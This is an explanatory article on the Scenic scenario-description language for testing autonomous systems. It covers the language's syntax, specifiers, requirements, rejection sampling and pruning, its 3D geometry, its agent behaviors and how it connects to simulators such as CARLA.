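# Scenic: a probabilistic programming language for describing test scenarios

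## What Scenic is and how a program describes a scene

Scenic is an open-source programming language for describing the surroundings in which a car, robot or aircraft operates. A Scenic program, usually a short one, defines a probability distribution over arrangements of physical objects, including each object's position, orientation, type and colour. Scenic draws arrangements from that distribution, a simulator turns them into camera images or test runs, and engineers use the results to train a system, test it or find out why it failed.

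Scenic addresses a shortage of useful data. Engineers who find a weakness in a machine-learning system traditionally collect more examples and retrain it. Real footage is slow and expensive to gather because someone has to label it, and some of the situations that matter most, such as car accidents, are rare or dangerous. Simulated images avoid this problem because the software that draws them already has the correct labels, but someone still has to decide what goes into each image. In the journal article *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues give the example of a road with 12 cars. If a program places the cars uniformly at random, some end up sideways or backward, and some occupy the same space. Engineers also often need more than realism because they want a particular kind of scene, such as bumper-to-bumper traffic, which takes about 20 lines to describe in Scenic.

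Scenic is a probabilistic programming language. In such a language, a variable can hold a random draw instead of a fixed value, so a program defines a distribution over results. The programmer can also impose conditions on the draws. For example, if `x` is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires `x > 0.5`, then `x` becomes uniform between 0.5 and 1. People mostly use these languages for inference: the program models how hidden causes produce data, the user supplies some data, and the software computes which causes are likely. An earlier language, Picture, used inference to recover a scene from an image.

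Scenic works in the other direction, from a program to scenes and from scenes to images. It uses no measured data, and the engineer chooses the conditions to produce cases worth testing. Inference and scene generation are still closely related, since many inference methods draw samples and could also generate scenes. Fremont and colleagues considered building Scenic as a library on top of an existing probabilistic language. They decided against it because Scenic's notation for placing objects was hard to fit into a library, and because a separate language could forbid constructs that interfere with fast sampling.

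According to Scenic's *Credits* page, the project started in Sanjit Seshia's research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Daniel Fremont led the design, working with Tommaso Dreossi, Shromona Ghosh, Xiangyu Yue, Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia. A Berkeley technical report described an early version in April 2018. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) presented the language at PLDI, a conference on programming languages. That version could describe only still scenes. Edward Kim joined for the extended version, *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which added agents that act over time and became the 2022 journal article. Eric Vin, Matthew Rhea and Ellen Kalvan added three-dimensional geometry in Scenic 3.0, described in a 2023 paper at the verification conference CAV. Fremont, now at UC Santa Cruz, is the main maintainer.

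The National Science Foundation funded the work through VeHICaL, a project on verified semi-autonomous systems. The other funders were the US defence research agency DARPA (partly through a programme credited on Assured Autonomy's *Scenic* page), Berkeley Deep Drive, and Toyota, through the iCyPhy research centre.

### A badly parked car

Two words need fixing before the first program. A *scene* is one concrete arrangement of objects, with all their properties, at one moment. A *scenario* is the whole distribution that a program defines, over scenes and over the way agents in them behave. The standard example in the papers is a scenario with a car that someone has parked at an angle to the curb. In the syntax of Scenic 3 it reads:

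```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model
ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
badAngle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg
new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing badAngle relative to roadDirection
```

The first line loads a world model, a library that defines the object types and places available in one simulator, here the video game Grand Theft Auto V. `Car`, `curb` and `roadDirection` come from this library, because Scenic itself has only general geometry built in.

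The second line creates a car and names it `ego`. The scenario is defined from the viewpoint of the ego, which is usually the system under test and here carries the camera. The line doesn't specify a position, so the car defaults to a random point on the road, facing along the road.

In the third line, `visible curb` is the part of the curb visible from the ego, and `on` picks a point on it uniformly at random. An `OrientedPoint` is a position with a direction, which helps construct the scene but never appears in it. In this library, the curb has the direction of traffic at every point, and `spot` inherits that direction. "Left of spot" therefore means away from the curb and into the road, whichever way the street runs on the map.

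The fourth line sets the angle. `Uniform(1.0, -1.0)` picks one of two signs with equal odds, and `Range(10, 20)` picks any number from 10 to 20, so the car is turned 10 to 20 degrees to one side or the other.

The last statement creates the parked car. The phrase `left of spot by 0.5` places the car's right side, not its centre, half a metre to the left of `spot`. The `facing` phrase turns the car by `badAngle` from the direction of the road at the car's position. Without `relative to roadDirection`, the angle would be measured from north, and the car could point in any direction relative to the street.

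The car is exactly half a metre from the curb only when it is parallel to it, because `left of spot` accounts for the car's width but not its angle. A car 2 m wide and 4.5 m long, turned by the full 20 degrees, would have one corner about 0.2 m over the curb line. If the road is the permitted area, Scenic discards such a scene because it breaks a built-in condition. The program therefore produces somewhat fewer long cars at steep angles than its fourth line alone would produce.

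This example no longer runs as printed in the older papers. According to Scenic's release notes, version 2.0 replaced the notation `(10, 20)` for a random interval with `Range(10, 20)`, and version 3.0 made the word `new` compulsory. The example still ships with the software, and Scenic's installation guide runs it with the option `--2d`, a compatibility mode for scenarios written when the language supported only two dimensions.

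### Classes, regions and random values

Much of the program's brevity comes from the definition of `Car`. A class in Scenic is a type of object with default values for its properties. The tutorial in Scenic's documentation gives the one for the game in a slightly simplified form, roughly as follows:

```
class Car:
    position: new Point on road
    heading: roadDirection at self.position
    model: CarModel.defaultModel()
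    width: self.model.width
    length: self.model.length
    requireVisible: True
```

The prefix `self` refers to another property of the same object. The heading depends on the position, and the width and length depend on the model, which in the 2019 experiments was a uniform choice among 13 types of car. Scenic evaluates the defaults afresh for each object, so two cars made with a bare `new Car` get independent positions and models. Any default gives way to a value in the program. (A class can set `heading` directly only in the flat mode; a library for three dimensions sets an orientation instead.)

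`road` and `curb` are regions, which are sets of points in space. A program can draw a random point from a region or test whether an object lies inside it. `roadDirection` is a vector field, which assigns an orientation to every point. A region can have a vector field attached as its preferred orientation, which is how `spot` got its direction from the curb. The value of an expression such as `15 deg relative to roadDirection` depends on position, since roads point different ways in different places. Inside an object definition, Scenic evaluates the expression at the position of the object being defined.

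Besides `Range` and `Uniform`, the built-in distributions include `Discrete`, which attaches weights to a list of options, and normal distributions with or without cut-offs. Users can add their own, such as one fitted to traffic data for the gap between cars. Random values can appear almost anywhere. The main exception is that an `if` or a loop outside the functions that steer agents may not depend on a random value. This restriction makes efficient sampling possible.

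One point about random values catches newcomers out. Consider these two lines:

```
x = Range(0, 1)
y = (x, x)
```

In a program that sets `x = Range(0, 1)` and `y = (x, x)`, `x` stands for a single draw from the distribution. If the draw is 0.3, `y` is (0.3, 0.3), so over many scenes the points fill only the diagonal of the unit square. To fill the whole square, a program has to write `(Range(0, 1), Range(0, 1))` or use `resample(x)`, which makes an independent draw from the same distribution. Sharing a draw is useful in a column of identical vehicles, where every car should be the same model. In the generic traffic scenes of Fremont and colleagues, each car deviates from the road direction by up to 10 degrees, and the program resamples the deviation so that the cars do not all deviate by the same angle.

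### Specifiers

The phrases `left of spot by 0.5` and `facing badAngle relative to roadDirection` are specifiers. A specifier sets one or more properties of an object. It is a function that takes the values of zero or more properties, called its dependencies, and returns values for other properties.

Scenic has this unusual design because people describe where things are in many ways. A car can be 3 m left of a taxi or one lane left of it, and these positions differ if the taxi is not parallel to its lane. It can also be 10 m behind the taxi as seen from the camera, or 10 m from it along a curving road. These descriptions depend on different information. Placing a car just left of a point that has no orientation of its own requires knowing the car's orientation first, while turning the car toward a point requires knowing its position first.

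In an ordinary object-oriented language the programmer would have to sort this out by hand. To park a car half a metre from the curb, the code would look something like this:

```
m = draw_car_model()
p = offset_left(curb_point, 0.5 + m.width / 2)
car = Car(position=p, model=m)
```

The programmer must choose the model before calling the constructor, because the car's position depends on its width and its width depends on the model. The programmer must then pass the same model to the constructor. A special constructor, `CarLeftOfBy(curb, 0.5)`, would hide the arithmetic, but another user might want a fixed model, a different width, or a car that faces the camera, and each combination would need its own constructor. Ten ways to give a position and five ways to give an orientation would require fifty constructors, but only fifteen specifiers.

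In Scenic the programmer writes `new Car left of spot by 0.5` and, to get a bus, adds `with model CarModel.models['BUS']`. A bus is wider than a car, so its centre moves further from the curb, and nothing else in the program changes. The order of the specifiers makes no difference. Scenic's *Specifiers Reference* gives the procedure that makes this work:

1. Collect the specifiers in the object's definition. If two of them set the same property with equal priority, stop with an error.
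2. List every property the object will have, from the specifiers and from its class.
3. Add the class's default values where no specifier sets a property, so that each property has one source.
4. Build a graph that links each specifier or default to the ones whose results it uses. If the graph has a cycle, stop with an error.
5. Sort the graph so that everything comes after what it depends on, and evaluate in that order.

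For the parked car, Scenic first evaluates the default for `model`, which depends on nothing. It then evaluates the default for `width`, followed by `left of`, which uses the width to compute the car's position. The `facing` specifier comes next because the road direction depends on that position.

The priorities in the first step let a specifier give a property a value that another specifier can override. For example, `left of spot` sets the position and also sets the reference direction to the orientation of `spot`, at priority 3, where 1 is the highest. A program can override this reference direction by setting it explicitly, without causing an error.

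Fremont and colleagues also give a definition that the procedure rejects. In current syntax it is:

```
new Car left of (0, 0), facing roadDirection
```

A bare pair of coordinates has no direction, so "left" here must mean the car's own left, and `left of` needs the car's orientation. But `facing roadDirection` needs the car's position to look up the direction of the road, so Scenic can't evaluate either one first. The parked-car program avoids this circular dependency because `spot` is an `OrientedPoint`, which has its own direction, so the only property of the car that `left of` needs is its width.

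### Requirements and mutation

Specifiers build a scene up piece by piece. Some conditions are much easier to state about the finished scene, and for these Scenic has requirements. Suppose an engineer wants a car that comes roughly toward the camera while driving in the proper direction:

```
ego = new Car on road
oncoming = new Car with viewAngle 30 deg,
    facing roadDirection,
    offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))
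require oncoming can see ego
```

The second car stands 20 to 40 m ahead of the ego and up to 10 m to either side. Its view cone is 30 degrees wide, so it can see the ego only if it is heading within about 15 degrees of straight at the ego. The last line of the program requires that it can, and Scenic discards the scenes that fail this test. Without that line, the programmer would have to work out in advance which stretches of road allow an oncoming car at that distance, and exclude one-way streets, for example. Instead, the program can place the ego uniformly over all roads, and in the scenes that remain, the ego stands only where oncoming traffic is possible.

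This is a hard requirement, which every scene must meet. A soft requirement sets a minimum probability. For example, `require[0.5] oncoming can see ego` makes the condition hold in at least half of the scenes on average. The actual share can be higher because some scenes would satisfy the condition anyway. Soft requirements are useful for training sets, where an engineer may want at least 90% of the images to include a car on the right side of the road without excluding images that lack one.

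The parked-car program contains no `require` line, but Scenic's built-in requirements keep the two cars from overlapping. The original language had three: every object must lie inside the workspace (the region that the world model or the program sets aside for objects), no two objects may intersect, and the ego must be able to see every object. The third made sense for a tool that produced pictures, since an object out of view would not appear in them. It makes less sense once agents move, because a car may start out of sight and arrive later. Scenic stopped applying the visibility rule by default in version 3.0. The parked car is still always in view because the game's `Car` class switches the rule back on with the line `requireVisible: True`. Programs can also permit collisions for a particular object.

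A new program can also add requirements to a scenario it imports. For example, it can import an existing scenario that involves a taxi and add one line requiring the taxi to be on Fifth Avenue, without changing the original file.

The `mutate` statement likewise alters a scenario without editing it, but it widens the range of scenes. Users typically start with a single known scene, such as one copied from real data or one in which a system failed, with every position written as a number. Adding `mutate taxi` applies normally distributed noise to the taxi's position and orientation, and `mutate taxi by 2` doubles the standard deviation. In the two-dimensional language, the default standard deviations were 1 m and 5 degrees. A bare `mutate` applies to every object. Scenic adds the noise after evaluating the rest of the program, so a car placed `left of taxi` does not follow when the noise shifts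 the taxi. Scenic then checks the requirements, so a mutated scene must still satisfy them.

Mutation produces scenes close to one example, while `new Car` on its own can place a car anywhere on the map. Fremont and colleagues expect that the most useful programs will usually fall between these extremes, specifying the relations that matter and leaving the rest random, as the badly parked car program does.

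## How Scenic samples scenes and handles 3D geometry

Fremont and colleagues define the distribution of a Scenic program by first running it without its requirements, making a random choice wherever it contains a distribution. They then discard every run that breaks a requirement and scale up the probabilities of the remaining runs so that they add up to 1. In the earlier example with `require x > 0.5`, this discards half of the runs and doubles the density of `x` above 0.5 from 1 to 2.

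Scenic's formal semantics is a set of rewrite rules. Each rule takes the statements still to run, the current values of the variables and the objects created so far, and produces the next state with a certain probability. Multiplying these probabilities along a run gives its probability (or density, for continuous values). The rule for `require` applies only if the condition is true. If the condition is false, no rule applies, so the run gets stuck and is discarded.

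The software follows this definition almost literally. It draws a complete scene, checks the requirements, and draws again if any of them fails. This method, called rejection sampling, works with any condition that a computer can check, and the scenes it accepts follow the intended distribution exactly.

Rejection sampling can waste many draws. If a random scene meets all the requirements with probability P, the sampler needs 1/P draws on average, which is 2 for `x > 0.5` and 100 for `x > 0.99`. Requirements also compound, so if five independent conditions each hold half the time, only one scene in 32 meets them all on average. If no scene can meet the requirements, rejection sampling would never finish, so Scenic's `generate` function stops after 2,000 attempts by default. Reaching that limit doesn't prove that the requirements are impossible to meet, because even when one scene in 1,000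 is valid, about 13.5% of calls will reach it without finding one.

Fremont and colleagues found that all the "reasonable" scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred attempts and produced a scene within a few seconds. Those scenarios were two-dimensional, and checking a scene took little computation.

### What a soft requirement guarantees

Soft requirements, written `require[p] B`, complicate the definition. According to Fremont and colleagues, the program enforces condition B with probability p and otherwise ignores it, which they say ensures that B holds with probability at least p. Whether this is true depends on whether the sampler keeps or redraws the random choice to enforce B after it rejects a scene.

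Suppose B holds in 20% of scenes when it isn't enforced, and the program contains `require[0.5] B`. If the sampler chooses once whether to enforce B and keeps that choice through all the redraws, then B is enforced in half of the final scenes and holds by chance in 20% of the other half. The fraction of final scenes that satisfy B is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Now suppose the sampler decides again after each rejection whether to enforce B. Of 100 draws, it enforces B in 50, and only 10 of those survive. The other 50 all survive, and 10 of them happen to satisfy B. So 20 of the 60 surviving scenes satisfy B. That is one third, well below the required half, because rejection removes draws in which B was enforced.

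With q for the probability that B holds unenforced, the two readings compare as follows:

| | Decision kept | Decision redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes satisfying B | p + (1 − p)q | q / (1 − p + pq) |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.2 | 60% | 33% |
| p = 0.9, q = 0.2 | 92% | 71% |
| Average draws for p = 0.5, q = 0.2 | 3 | 1.7 |

The formal semantics matches the second reading. It treats the choice to enforce B as an ordinary step of a run, so discarding the run also discards the choice. Taken literally, the semantics therefore does not give the guarantee that Fremont and colleagues state unless q is at least p/(1 + p), which is one third for p = 0.5.

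According to Scenic's *Scene Generation* page, the software first decides which requirements to enforce, then draws random values and checks them. If it rejects a sample, it draws new values but keeps the same set of enforced requirements. An engineer who uses a soft requirement to ask for a car on the right in at least 90% of training images will get at least that share on average. Whenever a soft requirement can fail, the software samples from a different distribution than the one in the published definition.

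### Pruning

Before sampling, Scenic can remove positions that cannot lead to a valid scene, which avoids some of the wasted draws. Fremont and colleagues call this pruning and describe four methods for it. Pruning leaves the distribution unchanged as long as it removes only those positions, because drawing uniformly from a large region and discarding the bad points is the same as drawing uniformly from what remains.

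Pruning by containment uses an object's size to rule out positions. If a car must lie entirely on the road and is at least 2 m wide, its centre can't be within 1 m of the road's edge, whichever way the car faces. Scenic therefore shrinks the road by 1 m on each side before it picks a position. On a road 7 m wide, this removes two sevenths of the area. If the car's model is random, the calculation has to use the narrowest one. A car near the new edge may still stick out if it stands at an angle, in which case Scenic rejects the scene and samples again.

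Pruning by orientation applies when two objects follow the direction of the road and both the distance and the angle between them are restricted. Suppose the second car must be within 40 m of the first and point roughly the opposite way. For each piece of road, Scenic finds the other pieces with a suitable direction and keeps only the points within 40 m of one. This removes no valid positions for the first car, because the second car must be on a suitable piece and the first can't be more than 40 m from it. Scenic discards a long one-way street entirely if there is no oncoming lane nearby. If each car may deviate from its road's direction by up to 10 degrees, Scenic allows 20 degrees of slack when it compares road directions.

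Pruning by size works in the same setting but uses the width of a whole group. In the bumper-to-bumper program, the lanes of cars are 3.5 m apart, so a single narrow lane can't hold the group. A car in the group can still be on a narrow piece of road if another car is on a different piece, so Scenic removes only the points on narrow pieces that are too far from every other piece.

Pruning by reachability rules out starting points from which an object can't reach its destination in time. If a car has a top speed of 10 m/s and must reach a junction within 5 seconds, it has to start within 50 m of the junction. If it must also stay on the road, the 50 m can be measured along the road. This also rules out a starting point that is 40 m from the junction in a straight line but 70 m away by road.

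Pruning cut the number of samples Fremont and colleagues needed, in some cases to a third or less. With a threefold reduction, about two thirds of the samples drawn without pruning would have landed in places that pruning rules out. The current software may gain less on some programs, because the version 3 documentation for the pruning module lists only pruning based on containment and relative heading.

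Pruning is also why an `if` or a loop may not depend on a random value outside behaviors, the functions that steer agents. Scenic prunes when it compiles a program, before it samples anything, so it needs a fixed list of objects and fixed relations between them. A line such as "if this coin comes up heads, add a truck" would change both from one sample to the next. Programmers can often work around the rule. For example, to put a car in a random lane that has a lane to its left, a program can filter the lanes first and then choose one at random from the result.

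### Solvers as an alternative

Several groups search for values that satisfy the conditions instead of drawing them blindly. *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search* (Babikian, Semeráth and Varró, 2023) turns a description of a traffic scene into numerical constraints, then improves candidate placements until they fit. Its language also supports a check for contradictions before the search begins, which can reveal that a description is impossible. Scenic may use up its 2,000 attempts without determining whether a valid scene exists.

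*Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (Rong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a logical solver to generate scenarios from descriptions in ordinary English. A language model, GPT-5, picks a route for each vehicle and writes constraints. For example, one car must at some moment be both 10 m from the intersection and 5 m in front of another car. The solver, Z3, then finds starting positions, speeds, accelerations and durations that satisfy all the constraints. During the simulation, Z3 repeatedly solves the problem with the latest state of the car under test, so the other vehicles adapt to what that car does. On 80 scenario descriptions, this method produced scenarios that matched the description more often than a learned generator did.

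*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) applies a similar idea to OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry language in which a tester can state the intent of a scenario and leave the details to the simulation software. RoadLogic uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming, to choose the high-level plan, and a motion planner then works out the movements. *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (2026) criticizes the external solver for adding computing time.

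Solvers have a clear advantage when valid scenes are very rare. Random sampling would waste thousands of draws on a scene in which one car must cut in at an exact distance. But a solver returns any arrangement that fits, without accounting for how often it should occur, and those frequencies matter a great deal in a training set. Rong and colleagues measured how well their scenarios matched the descriptions, so their results don't show whether a solver would outperform rejection sampling on the less constrained programs typical of Scenic.

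Running steps in parallel can also speed up rejection sampling, without a solver. *Sceniris* (2025) does this for the main steps of Scene Synthesizer, a generator that places objects by rejection and tries one position at a time.

A solver also needs each condition written as a formula, while rejection sampling needs only a test it can run on a finished scene. This difference matters more in three dimensions, where the tests involve irregular shapes and lines of sight.

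### Orientation and placement in three dimensions

Before version 3.0, Scenic described an object's orientation with a single angle on a flat map. In *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) replaced it with three angles. Yaw turns an object left or right, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tilts it sideways. Scenic applies them in that order, each around one of the object's own axes, which turn with the object.

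The rotations start from the object's `parentOrientation`. By default this is the global coordinate system, but specifiers that place one object relative to another set it to the other object's orientation. Scenic's tutorial describes an example of this kind:

```
new Object ahead of plane by 100, with roll 180 deg
```

The new object is 100 m ahead of the plane and points the same way, but upside down. If the plane is climbing, the new object is farther along the same upward line, and the programmer doesn't have to calculate any angles.

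Some phrases that were clear on a flat map became ambiguous in 3D. An aircraft "facing toward" a runway might be level and pointing in the runway's direction, or its nose might point down at the runway itself. In Scenic 3.0, the specifier `facing toward` sets only the yaw, while `facing directly toward` also sets the pitch. Vin and colleagues illustrate this with a ball 1.25 m up and two toy planes at ground level, one on each side of the ball and 2 m away. The plane with `facing toward` stays level, while the one with `facing directly toward` points its nose up by about 32 degrees.

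The old `on` specifier put an object's centre at a random point of a region, which in three dimensions would sink a chair halfway into the floor. The new one puts the object's base there instead, normally the middle of its underside. A class for paintings could define the base as the middle of the back, so that `on wall` hangs them properly.

Sloping ground raised another problem. Suppose one car should stand 10 m ahead of another on an uneven mountain road. `ahead of` gets the distance right, but it measures straight ahead from the rear car and can push the front car into the hillside. `on` puts the car on the surface, but at a random place. In Scenic 2, using both was an error because both set the position. In Scenic 3.0, `on` is a modifying specifier: if another specifier has already set a position, `on` projects it down onto the surface. Vin and colleagues show the effect with a tilted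 cube floating above a floor:

```
new Chair below air_cube, on floor
```

`below` finds the spot under the cube, and `on` moves it down to the floor. Both specifiers also supply a parent orientation, `below` at priority 3 and `on` at priority 2. The lower number takes precedence, so the chair takes its orientation from `on` and stands upright instead of leaning with the cube. Without `on floor`, the chair would hang in the air at the cube's angle.

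### Shapes and visibility

Scenic 2 treated every object as a box. This causes few problems for cars on a road, but the box around a chair tucked under a table overlaps the table's box, so Scenic 2 counted the two as colliding and rejected the scene. A program that required such a chair had no valid scenes.

In Scenic 3.0, an object can have any shape that a mesh (a surface made of triangles) can describe. Scenic checks whether the meshes themselves intersect and whether the whole object lies inside a region. According to Scenic's release notes, earlier versions checked only the object's corners, so a long vehicle could cut across the inside of a bend and still count as being on the road.

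These checks are slow, and rejection sampling repeats them for every failed draw. Vin and colleagues therefore added quick tests for easy cases, which make sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster. Scenic's source code also contains an optional test that checks all the objects for collisions at once. If it finds one, the scene is invalid and the other checks are unnecessary.

Visibility checks changed in a similar way. Scenic 2 tested whether the corners of an object's box fell within the viewer's field of view, and ignored anything blocking the view. Vin and colleagues describe a simulated intersection where buildings hide an approaching car. Scenic 2 would label the car as visible in an image that doesn't show it, and a detector trained on that image would learn from a wrong label.

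The new version checks whether an object is visible by tracing rays. According to Scenic's documentation, it first tries shortcuts, such as ruling out any object beyond the viewing distance. If these don't give an answer, Scenic works out the range of angles in which a ray could hit the object and sends rays only there. It discards rays that miss the object or would hit another object first. If any rays remain, the object is visible. A small part that sticks out from behind a wall can fall between two rays, so users can increase the ray density, which takes more computing.

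### The robot vacuum test

Vin and colleagues tried the new features on the iRobot Create, a robot vacuum, in the robotics simulator Webots. They required it to clean at least a third of a room within 5 minutes.

The program furnishes the room at random. The dining area has a table of varying size, with three chairs tucked in and a fourth lying on the floor. In the living area, a coffee table stands in front of a couch, with gaps around them roughly as wide as the robot vacuum. The program scatters toys shaped like small boxes, cylinders, cones and spheres, stacks three box-shaped toys, and puts the vacuum at a random spot. Finally, a `mutate` statement shifts and turns the furniture slightly.

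They ran the vacuum's default controller with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 toys, 25 simulations each, and gave every run a robustness value, which measures how strongly the run satisfies a specification and is negative if the run violates it. Here the value is the share of the floor cleaned minus one third, so a run that cleans 30% scores about −0.03 and fails. The average fell clearly as the number of toys rose, and with 16 toys, 11 of the 25 runs (44%) failed. With so few runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. The downward trend across all 150 runs is better supported than the exact failure rate.

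In these rooms, the vacuum drives under the coffee table, toys roll under the dining table, and the chairs stand partly beneath it. Scenic 2 would have rejected these arrangements because the objects' flat boxes overlap. It would have kept only rooms with open floor around every piece of furniture, leaving out the tight spaces where a robot vacuum is likely to have trouble.

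## How agents act over time and how simulators run a scenario

Scenic has supported moving agents since version 2.0. For a scenario with them, it produces a starting scene and a policy, which is a function that takes the history of the run so far and returns each agent's next actions, such as a throttle setting or a steering angle. Its output can be random, so two runs from the same scene may differ.

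Scenic leaves the simulator to compute trajectories, the paths that objects follow. As Fremont and colleagues explain, the effect of an action depends on the physics of the domain, which differs between cars, aircraft and underwater vehicles. A policy also lets agents react to the system under test. If the test car brakes earlier than expected, a car on a fixed path might run into it, while a car with a policy can slow down.

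The drawback is that Scenic has to simulate a run to check whether the run breaks a requirement, though it can rule out some starting positions beforehand using an object's top speed.

### One time step

Time advances in fixed steps. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the default is 0.1 seconds, according to CARLA's guide to Scenic, so a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 1 m between decisions. Scenic's *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios* sets out what happens in each step. Slightly simplified, the order is:

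1. Scenic checks whether the run has already broken a requirement. If it has, Scenic rejects the run.
2. It runs the monitors, functions that watch the simulation without controlling any object.
3. It checks whether the scenario should end.
4. It runs each agent's behavior until the behavior has chosen its actions for this step.
5. It passes the actions to the simulator, which advances by one step.
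6. It reads back the new position, speed and other changing properties of every object.

At each time step, Scenic collects all the agents' choices before it carries any of them out, so no agent sees another's move from the same step. The order of the agents matters only if their behaviors share a variable. In that case, Scenic by default runs the agents in the order the program defines them.

### Behaviors that pause

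A behavior is written like an ordinary function, but it pauses whenever it reaches `take`, which issues actions, or `wait`, which lets a step pass without any. After the simulator has advanced, the behavior continues from the same line. Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* tutorial extends the badly parked car with a car that pulls into the road as the ego approaches. A behavior for this can be as short as:

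```
behavior WaitUntilClose(threshold=15):
    while (distance from self to ego) > threshold:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
```

At each step the parked car measures its distance to the ego and does nothing while that is more than 15 m. Once the ego is within 15 m, `do` starts another behavior from Scenic's driving library that steers the car along its lane. Without the `wait`, the loop would run forever within a single step, since the distance can't change until the simulator moves the cars.

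In a behavior, an `if` or loop may depend on a random value. Scenic draws the value during the simulation, each time the behavior reaches the line that contains it. A behavior can therefore draw a braking distance before a loop and keep it for the whole run, while drawing a new braking strength at every step inside the loop.

### Interrupts

Drivers often have to break off one manoeuvre to deal with something more urgent. In Scenic, a programmer can add such exceptions to an existing behavior without rewriting it. The following code, adapted from the tutorial, describes a car that follows its lane, overtakes obstacles and avoids collisions:

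```
behavior Drive():
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()    # normal driving
    interrupt when self.distanceToNextObstacle() < 20:
        do Overtake()              # lower priority
    interrupt when self.timeToCollision() < 5:
        do AvoidCrash()            # higher priority
```

Suppose the car comes up behind a slow truck. When the gap falls below 20 m, Scenic suspends lane following and starts the overtaking behavior. If an oncoming car then brings the time to collision below 5 seconds, Scenic suspends overtaking and starts collision avoidance. Interrupts lower in the list take priority over those above them, so the 20 m rule can't interrupt collision avoidance. When collision avoidance finishes, the car resumes overtaking where it left off and returns to lane following only after passing the truck.

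A handler can use `abort` to leave the whole `try` block when the interrupted behavior shouldn't resume, such as when a car should turn left at a junction and must stop following its lane for good. Interrupts can also be nested, and an outer one takes priority over those inside it. For example, a programmer can wrap `Drive` in another behavior that makes the car brake for 5 seconds in a certain area, whether it is following its lane or overtaking.

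A suspended behavior may also resume in a situation it wasn't written for. For example, a car that swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a crash is no longer in a lane. The programmer can therefore give a behavior invariants, such as `self in road`, which Scenic checks whenever the behavior resumes. By default, Scenic rejects the entire run if an invariant is broken. This can bias a test set, because the rejected runs may be those with the most violent evasive manoeuvres. To keep these runs, the programmer can catch the error and have the car steer back onto the road.

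### Combining scenarios

Since version 2.1, programmers have also been able to build large scenarios from small ones. The statement `do ParkedCar(), ParkedCar(0.5)` runs two copies of a parked-car scenario at once, with different gaps to the curb. Consecutive `do` statements run scenarios one after the other, and interrupts can switch between scenarios as they do between behaviors.

For something like general city traffic, `do choose` picks a scenario at random from those possible at the current location. In an example from Fremont and colleagues, a driver running a red light has weight 2, and a jaywalker and a parked car each have weight 1. On a road with no shoulder, the parked car is impossible, so the red-light runner's probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If no option is possible, Scenic rejects the run.

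A scenario can also temporarily change an object that another scenario created. For instance, a scenario in which a parked car pulls out in front of a lead car can give the lead car a more careful behavior, then restore its old behavior when the scenario ends.

### Requirements over time

In Scenic 2, programmers could use `require always` for a condition that must hold at every step of a run and `require eventually` for one that must hold at some step. For anything more complicated, they had to write a monitor that stored what had happened so far and rejected the run if it violated the condition. Fremont and colleagues needed eight lines for a rule about the order in which three cars enter an intersection.

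Scenic 3.0 accepts any condition in linear temporal logic, a standard notation for statements about sequences of events. Its operators are `always`, `eventually`, `next` (at the following step) and `until`, and they combine with "and", "or" and "not". Vin and colleagues write a rule that cars A and B must enter after car C as a single statement:

```
require (carA not in intersection and carB not in intersection
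         until carC in intersection)
```

Monitors are still useful for conditions that involve counting, such as a limit of 100 steps in the intersection. Since version 3.0, a program must enable each monitor with `require monitor`.

Linear temporal logic was designed for runs that never end, but a simulation has to stop. If a run stops before the ego reaches the intersection, `eventually ego in intersection` isn't strictly false, because the ego might have arrived later. Scenic therefore uses a variant called RV-LTL, which gives provisional verdicts for unfinished runs. An `eventually` condition that hasn't come true counts as presumably false, and an `always` condition that hasn't failed counts as presumably true. Scenic rejects a run as soon as a requirement is definitely broken, or at the end if a requirement is presumably false.

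Vin and colleagues used this in their scenario with buildings that hide an approaching car at an intersection. The ego must yield there, and the hardest cases for its perception system are those in which the crossing car appears late. To get such cases, they added one line:

```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

This keeps only runs in which the crossing car stays hidden until it is within 75 m. Because `until` also requires its second condition to come true, runs in which the car never gets that close are excluded. The line sets no condition after that point, so the car may stay hidden or disappear again. In the example run, it is hidden at 2 seconds, visible at 2.5 and 4 seconds, and hidden again at 4.5.

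Rejecting a run usually wastes more computing time than rejecting a scene, because the simulator has already done part of the work. According to Scenic's release notes, when runs failed, versions before 3.0 tried up to 100 simulations from the same starting scene by default. Version 3.0 tries one and then requires a new scene, because further attempts from the same scene may well fail in the same way.

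The old default could also distort the distribution. Suppose two starting scenes are equally likely, but random choices by the agents give scene A a 50% chance of an acceptable run and scene B only 5%. Scenic's definition requires simply discarding bad runs, so A should appear ten times as often as B. But with 100 attempts per scene, B produces an acceptable run 99.4% of the time, so the two appear almost equally often.

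### Connecting a simulator

Connecting Scenic to a new simulator requires a world model and an interface layer. As Scenic's *Interfacing to New Simulators* explains, the world model lists the object types and places, and for moving agents it also lists the actions they can take. The interface layer is Python code that creates the objects in the simulator. For moving agents, it must also carry out their actions at every step and read back the results.

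The work needed to run a Scenic scenario depends on the simulator. Grand Theft Auto V is a closed commercial game with no format for describing scenes, so Fremont and colleagues wrote a plugin that calls the game's internal functions to create cars and set the camera, time of day and weather. They also had no usable road map, so they recovered one from an image of the game world. The map was imperfect, and they had to remove bad scenes by hand.

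CARLA is much easier to connect because it was built for research on self-driving cars. It supports OpenDRIVE, a standard file format for road networks, and Scenic's driving library reads lanes, intersections and traffic directions directly from OpenDRIVE files. CARLA's developers contributed much of the interface.

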